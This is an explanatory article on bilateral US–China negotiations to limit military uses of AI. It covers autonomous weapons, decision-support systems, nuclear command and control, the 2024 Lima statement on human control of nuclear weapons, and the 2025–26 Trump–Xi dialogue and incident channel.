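# Bilateral government negotiations to limit military applications of artificial intelligence

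## What are governments trying to limit, and why do they do it in pairs?

In bilateral negotiations on military artificial intelligence, two governments discuss what AI may and may not do in their armed forces. Military AI includes software that schedules repairs or sorts satellite pictures, as well as drones that find and strike targets on their own, but diplomats never discuss most of it. The talks concern uses that could start a war by mistake or make one harder to stop, especially those that involve nuclear weapons.

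The United States and China are the most important pair, though their two rounds of talks have produced little in writing. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to restart the official dialogue, and they discussed AI again in Washington in September.

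### Three uses of military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. An early, simple example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it picks up a radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, objects that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

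Harpy seeks out radars, but the current dispute is mostly over machines that could seek out people, and it is unclear how many of those are in use. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but that people still control them remotely. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

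A decision-support system is software that gives commanders assessments or recommendations but does not itself act. US forces used one, the Maven Smart System made by Palantir, in the 2026 war with Iran. It collected and analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. An officer reads each recommendation and decides whether to give the order. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, describes that war as the US military's most extensive use of AI so far.

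Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Early warning is one part of it. Satellites scan for the heat of missile launches, computers sort real launches from noise, and officers pass the result to whoever can order a response. AI could do the sorting faster and also draw up options for the leader to choose from.

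Diplomats tend to discuss these uses separately. Autonomous weapons have their own United Nations forum, while the best-known promise about nuclear weapons and AI came from a meeting between two presidents. Decision-support systems don't fit clearly into either set of talks. The UN's guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so a tool like Maven is outside that description as long as an officer approves each strike.

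### How AI could make a crisis worse

Suppose two navies are shadowing each other in a disputed strait, both with armed drones overhead. One drone mistakes a patrol boat's turn for an attack and fires. The other side's defences return fire within seconds. Several exchanges take place before either capital hears of it, and neither government can tell whether the first shot was ordered or caused by a fault.

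No case of this kind between major powers has become public, but Chinese and American specialists both take the mechanism seriously. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it in some detail. The collection comes from a Tsinghua University centre that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warns that governments may read a system failure as hostile intent, and that malfunctions become harder to distinguish from deliberate attacks as systems grow more autonomous and opaque. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, adds that combat could move too fast for human commanders to keep up, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that nobody can contain.

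The worry with decision-support systems is that people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestion over their own doubts, which psychologists call automation bias. If the software rates an enemy attack as likely, the commander may get no explanation that anyone can check in time. The rating could be wrong because the training data was poor, or because the enemy fed the system forged video or broke into it. Qi expects the risk of strategic misjudgment to rise sharply when leaders rely too heavily on such advice at tense moments.

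The nuclear version of this problem is false warning, which predates modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors. People who want machines kept away from nuclear decisions often cite Petrov, but the case also supports the opposite argument, since better software might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm. It does show that an automated system can report a false attack with high confidence, and that Petrov had the time and the standing to doubt it.

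A less obvious nuclear danger exists even if AI is kept out of nuclear command. A country deters attack partly by keeping enough weapons hidden to strike back after being hit. Qi argues that if AI helps a stronger rival find those hidden missiles, the weaker side could face a "use it or lose it" dilemma, in which waiting to be sure of an attack means risking the whole force. A promise that a person will make the launch decision does nothing to reduce this danger, because that person would be more frightened and have less time to decide.

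Both governments have admitted to some of these fears. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. She also notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern Washington does not share. Both countries also want AI for better intelligence, quicker targeting and cheaper administration. Qi warns that this could lead them to "win the race but lose security."

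### What "human control" can mean

The most common phrase in these talks is "human control", the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. States have not agreed on a definition. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. China says military AI should stay under human control but does not specify how much.

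This leaves room for very different practices. Suppose a system recommends striking a building and a commander has 20 seconds to approve or refuse. In one headquarters, the commander has watched the building all morning, has a live picture of it and knows who is inside, and the strike happens only if the commander approves it. In another, the strike goes ahead unless the commander refuses in time. This is the fortieth recommendation of the hour, the screen shows a map reference and a score that the commander cannot independently check, and superiors will want a reason for any refusal.

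Both headquarters could truthfully report that they keep a person in charge of every strike. They differ in what the commander knows, how freely the commander can refuse, and what happens by default, none of which is specified by the phrase "a person in charge". A foreign government could not easily tell from outside which arrangement its rival was using.

The wording in the nuclear case is just as loose. "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers the moment of decision, but not obviously the software that reported incoming missiles or the software that ranked the possible responses. Qi thinks it is a mistake to picture the problem as a machine taking over the launch decision, because AI enters at many points in a long chain of people and equipment. Sun Chenghao, in the same collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic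 and suggests that the two countries go through the chain step by step and agree which parts should be off limits. That would take much more work than agreeing on a sentence, and it would require both militaries to describe systems they prefer not to discuss.

### The multilateral talks

The longest-running negotiation, on autonomous weapons, takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts finished a three-year effort by adopting a report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. By then members had agreed on a definition of the weapons and on some basic principles, Burkhalter writes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference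 in Geneva?*. At a review conference in November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States offered five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. The compromise, reached on 21 November, gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Members have put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is done, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

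Other efforts cover military AI more broadly but require less of states. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. This non-binding text calls for military AI to comply with international law and for safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, and in June 2026 Qi was still citing it as the American statement of principle. Support for REAIM's own documents has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed the one from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.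 The UN has added another forum on military uses of AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) discusses.

### Why governments talk in pairs

The most practical reason to negotiate in pairs is that only two governments have to agree. The convention in Geneva works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. In November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel prevented them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The UN General Assembly can avoid a veto because it votes by majority, and 163 states have supported a resolution there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But an Assembly resolution does not bind the countries that build the weapons.

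The number of countries with the relevant capability also matters. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, calls the United States and China the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and Sun argues that no framework for the technology can work without both, while denying that this amounts to the two running the world. The argument is strong for nuclear weapons, which nine countries possess, but much weaker for autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told NPR that some of these weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would do little about those, but it could still reduce the chance of the worst kind of war, one between nuclear powers.

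Secrecy is another reason to negotiate in pairs. A government that explains which limits it could accept reveals something about what its systems do, and in Geneva it would reveal this to more than a hundred delegations. Private bilateral talks keep the information from third countries, the press and opponents at home, but not from the rival, from whom a military most wants to hide it. Sun concedes that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual openness in the near term, and advises the two sides to build on principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks.

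Negotiating in pairs reduces the number of vetoes to two, and pairs get further partly because they attempt less. The United States resisted binding rules in Geneva and has not offered them to China either. Lonergan observes that the dialogue and the incident channel the two countries discussed in 2026 would restrain neither side's AI and have no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that aim to reduce misunderstanding and leave forces as they are. A small understanding between two countries may grow to include others. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the American and Chinese principle on nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN.

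Because the meetings are private, outsiders depend on what governments choose to publish afterwards. A readout is one government's summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. A fact sheet, which the White House favours, lists what one government says the two sides agreed or achieved. A joint statement is a text that both governments issue, and it usually has no legal force. After most meetings the two governments publish only separate accounts, and a promise in one may be missing from the other.

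## How did the United States and China reach their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons?

The United States began seeking a nuclear promise from China before the two countries held talks on AI. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that Washington would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The United States, Britain and France had already made a commitment of this kind. American officials had also included it in the February 2023 version of their own non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, but they had removed it by November, just before Biden first took up AI with Xi at a summit. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, explained that many governments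 welcomed the statement but thought the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. She did not want it to become "a stumbling block" to endorsement, as Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at a country house in Woodside, California. Chinese documents usually place this summit in San Francisco, about 40 km away.

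Patrick, Magnier and Wang's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, in the South China Morning Post, raised expectations for the 2023 summit between the two presidents. It cited two unnamed sources who expected the presidents to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Specialists doubted this. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, told readers the day before the summit that he would be "shocked" by such a pledge. He had heard instead about a possible working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls (*Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, 2023). Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* made a similar forecast.

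A ban on autonomous weapons would have been difficult to negotiate because of how Beijing defines them. It tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can shut it off after release. Breaking Defense noted that this excludes the vast majority of systems a military might want to build. The rumoured agreement on nuclear weapons looked easier. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit" and thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

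Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in 2023, but they announced no limits on its military use. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks." Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is just as brief. Biden told reporters that experts from both countries would get together to discuss "risk and safety issues" but did not elaborate. Good Morning America pointed out that the leaders issued no joint statement.

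The same American readout covered the armed forces in a separate paragraph that did not mention AI. The two countries would resume high-level military contacts, defence policy talks and telephone calls between theatre commanders. AI therefore had its own civilian channel from the start.

A later account by Sullivan makes the rumour look less far-fetched. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the two governments had been negotiating the statement for more than a year when Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. That puts the start of the negotiations at about the time of Woodside, or earlier. The newspaper's sources may have heard of a real American request and mistaken it for a settled deal.

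### Geneva, May 2024

The experts met six months after the summit. Shortly before the meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control over nuclear weapons and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*.

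The American officials who briefed the press on the Geneva meeting were much more guarded. They wanted an exchange of views, not a joint statement, and would not say in advance whether nuclear weapons would come up, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They grouped the meeting with civilian efforts on AI safety, such as the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and did not mention the American campaign for responsible military use of AI. Still, one official complained that China's rapid deployment of AI across its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reported.

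The officials also announced that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation." They meant mainly export controls, the American limits on selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese wanted to discuss those controls more than anything else.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's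 central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry in its account of the talks (White House, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, 2024; Global Times, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024).

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

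The American and Chinese delegations differed more in who led them than in who attended. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that Beijing gave the lead to the diplomats who manage relations with Washington, with the agencies that govern technology in support. On that reading, China treated AI as one more subject on which to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate change, while the Americans had come to talk about managing a dangerous technology. A common explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people to meet each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, facing Chinese foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. That explanation is partly right, but the Chinese science ministry and internet regulator also attended.

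The Chinese may also have been less worried. Sullivan thinks they found talk of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as Chinese officials suggested. Sullivan also pointed to distrust, saying that the Chinese tend to regard any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap." Both men were speaking in 2026 for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which includes no account from a Chinese participant.

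The published accounts have little in common beyond the courtesies:

- **Tone.** The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional and constructive".
- **Complaints.** The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", meaning the People's Republic of China. The Chinese set out their "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in the field, in the English version from CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).
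- **Global rules.** China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The American statement mentioned building "global consensus" but not the UN.
- **What next.** The Americans affirmed the need for open lines of communication on AI risk. The Chinese account had both sides reaffirming what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Neither gave a date for another meeting.

The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guesses that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which would make even the American complaint largely civilian. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons or any other military use of AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) nevertheless describes the meeting as focused on military applications. The agendas and the lists of agencies make that hard to believe, though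 military applications evidently came up.

American officials had described the Geneva meeting as the first of several. No other took place under Biden, according to NewsTimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, although Geopolitechs had reported an agreement to hold a second. No participant has given a single reason, but neither side had much incentive to meet again. The United States had ruled out bargaining over the subject China cared about most, and China had shown little interest in what the Americans went to Geneva to discuss.

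The US presidential election, less than six months away, made matters worse because Chinese officials could see that a new administration might not honour what this one offered. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that Trump might suspend the talks if he won.

Sullivan concedes that the Geneva talks "didn't produce any significant results", but adds that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

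### Lima, November 2024

The two governments agreed on the nuclear statement even though their expert talks had failed, and the reason is not obvious. At the start of autumn 2024, the prospects for agreement looked poor. China had not endorsed the document from that September's summit on military AI in Seoul, which a reporter later described to Sullivan as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* refers to months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms.

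Sullivan disagrees that the statement was an easy promise, saying that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit." He gives two reasons for the difficulty. The first is that the Chinese are habitually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be seen to differ from Russia on a nuclear question if it agreed to the language with the United States.

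Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump had won the presidential election less than two weeks earlier. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Biden wanted to keep relations steady through the change of government and preserve the gains of the past few years. When reporters asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing but said the two countries now had an agreement that they did not have at Woodside.

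The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting rather than a single text. The White House released *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry released its own readout, which Pekingnology reprints in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, and a ministry spokesperson then gave more detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table sets their passages on AI and nuclear weapons side by side.

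| Subject | US readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a need that Biden and Xi "affirmed" | The same words, but the presidents "stressed" the need | The same words, and the presidents "affirmed" the need |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Consider the risks seriously and "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |
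| Risks of AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation and benefits | Improve international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" | Enhance international cooperation and promote "AI for good and for all" | The same as the main Chinese readout |
| Further talks on AI | No date or format | No date or format | No date or format |

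The two governments agree completely on the nuclear clause. The difference in verb hardly matters, since the Chinese ministry used both. The American readout and the spokesperson's overview also use nearly the same phrases in the same order throughout the passage. Two press offices would be unlikely to do this by accident, so the negotiators had probably agreed on the paragraph in advance.

China's two versions differ. The main one includes Xi's endorsement of human control over nuclear weapons but leaves out his acceptance of the need for caution about AI in the rest of the armed forces. The overview lists that point under "common understandings", so Beijing could not easily disown it, but Beijing gave it less prominence than Washington did.

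### What the sentence covers

In the sentence on nuclear weapons, the presidents addressed only the decision to use them. Many people have made it sound broader. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, wrongly reported that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes much that happens before and after that decision.

The United States, Britain and France had agreed to broader wording, promising to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" would naturally cover early warning and the assessments that advisers give a president, and "executing" would cover passing the order to the crews who launch. The Lima sentence has neither word, so either country could hand those steps to AI and still keep to it, as long as a person made the final choice.

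The statement on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Readers take it to be about AI because the sentences around it are on that subject in all three versions, and because Sullivan told reporters that day that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". Read literally, it could apply to any automatic launch system, old or new, which might be an advantage. But the presidents did not say what they meant by human control.

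The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons. The drones mentioned in the 2023 newspaper rumour fall, at most, under its sentence about a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI. It is hard to name a weapon that this sentence would rule out, since no government would call its own programmes imprudent.

Another danger has drawn more attention since. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). This could happen even if both countries fully complied with the Lima statement, because a human could control the decision to use nuclear weapons while knowing very little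 about what was happening.

The governments also provided no way to check compliance. They did not arrange to exchange information about their launch procedures, report changes in them, or name anyone to follow up. Sullivan told reporters that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He described the statement instead as "nuclear risk reduction", his term for practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation.

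### Was it an achievement?

Sullivan argued that the statement mattered because the United States and China had never said this together before, and in 2026 he called it "a breaking of the seal". He presented it as a foundation for further work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. He described a long-term risk that two countries with large arsenals and advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He did not think that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine.

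Some outside observers were also impressed. GZERO Media called the statement "a big victory" for Biden. CEPA, a Washington think tank, was struck that the two rivals were discussing such things at all, and took Sullivan's briefing as a sign that their nuclear discussions were much deeper than outsiders had guessed. That inference may be too generous. A long negotiation over one sentence is good evidence of persistence, but the two sides could have held it without describing any equipment.

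In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, each country already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this as a model for later understandings, but if they are right, the statement changed nothing about how either arsenal works. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) was harsher about the whole summit, on the ground that whatever a departing president launches has "little value".

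These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Sullivan conceded most of what MacCarthy and Schonander say about conduct when he said there was no imminent danger. No public evidence suggests that either country altered a procedure, cancelled a programme or gave up an option because of the Lima statement. But China did become willing to endorse the principle publicly alongside the United States, two months after staying out of the Seoul document and despite Russia's objections to similar language. Reaching that point took more than a year, which indicates that Beijing saw a downside to making the statement.

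The statement is a modest gain, but diplomats can quote it to a government that seems to be drifting away from it, and build on it when they ask for something broader, such as a promise about early warning. The Biden administration had little time to do either before Trump took office. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the understanding.

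During the handover he urged Trump's advisers to continue the dialogue with China, but he recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model, which made American officials even warier. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told The New York Times that American officials had been relaxed about including China in safety discussions partly because they felt sure of their lead. By May 2026, when Trump went to Beijing, neither government had published any further detail on what the nuclear sentence meant.

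## What have Trump and Xi agreed about military AI?

Both governments confirm that Trump and Xi agreed that their officials will hold a dialogue on AI and that each country will be able to alert the other to serious AI incidents. Neither agreement is about weapons. The presidents may also have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had in a television interview on 20 November 2026, the day after they met in Shenzhen, but China's published accounts of the meeting don't include such an agreement.

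### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi first met during Trump's second term on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, where they mostly discussed trade. Xi listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, but neither government pursued cooperation on AI. Trump planned to visit Beijing the following April, then postponed the trip to May because of the war with Iran, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. By then, two years had passed since the two governments' only official talks on AI risk, in Geneva.

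In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. Bessent mentioned the agreement first, and on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", The Standard reported. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

Bessent described a non-military purpose for the talks. He wanted them to stop the most capable models from spreading to groups outside any government's control, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The fear is that criminals or terrorists will get a model that can, for example, break into banks. Washington and Beijing can discuss that danger fairly easily because neither has to describe its own weapons.

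He also told CNBC that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in the technology. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials presented the dialogue as a joint effort by two AI powers. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which aisafetychina took as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of safety questions.

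AI was a minor part of how the visit was presented. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, promoted "Historic Deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. DigiChina's editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford. In July another Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was ready to work with the United States to carry out what the presidents had agreed on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). The two governments are not known to have held a session until September.

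### New York and Washington

Officials returned to AI through the trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and their teams discussed AI as well as tariffs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

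Bessent then said he had agreed with He on a formal communication mechanism, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked Guo to confirm this. Guo declined, referred the reporter to what China had already published about the trade consultations, and suggested putting specific questions to the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

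Two days later China confirmed most of it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", a vaguer term than Bessent's earlier "emergency hotline". The White House had used the phrase "bilateral communication channel" the day before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording.

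This was the third time American and Chinese presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, after Woodside in 2023 and Beijing in May. The word "next" in the Chinese list suggests that Beijing counted the conversation in New York as the first session. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Chinese state television (CCTV) called the incident channel an important breakthrough. Wu (2026) judged in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts saw value in working groups that could stop problems from escalating.

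The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Zhao, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026), which falls short of adopting the term. Xinhua's list of outcomes used only "AI". On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the official term throughout the US government. CCTV reported that he objected to "artificial" because it suggested something fake.

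The dispute over a name is minor, but it is relevant to what happened in Shenzhen. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to something that Beijing had only tolerated.

Xi asked for more than Trump did. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and that humans must keep control of the technology. Xinhua reported that Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. But Trump also said publicly that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) drew the same contrast.

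The two sides discussed military relations separately from AI, as they had at Woodside. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua listed this agreement after the eight numbered outcomes, alongside the search for the remains of missing American servicemen, and did not connect it to AI.

| Meeting | What both sides reported on AI | What only the US side reported | What only the Chinese side reported |
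|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No agreement | Nothing | AI as one possible field of cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue | Its purpose: to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A joint role in the "development and governance" of AI |
| New York, September 2026 | Discussion of AI during trade talks | An emergency hotline | Nothing |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | The dialogue, a session due in November, and an incident channel | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Xi's call for human control of AI |
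| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No specific commitment | Human involvement in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Xi's call for AI to remain "under human control" |

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that the presidents' meeting would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as ChinaTechNews reported. This put human control on the American agenda, but as a general principle for the technology. Xie spoke at the same dinner. In the account by Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he hoped for more cooperation in trade, science and culture,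 and did not respond to Bessent's points about AI.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that they held hands and briefly hugged, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which he called "very important". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi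 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The broadest of these, Bessent's first version, would apply to every patrol, air-defence battery and targeting cell in both armed forces. If both governments meant it, it would be the most far-reaching promise any two rivals have made about military AI. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but for military AI in general they called only for prudence and responsibility.

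### "Any military decisions" and "major military actions"

Bessent's versions differ in which decisions they cover and what they require. The first covers any military decision but requires only that a human be "involved", which a person can be without controlling the decision. The second covers only major actions but bans autonomy, which at least means that the software can't act alone. The last is the weakest, since it covers only major operations and requires only that a human be involved.

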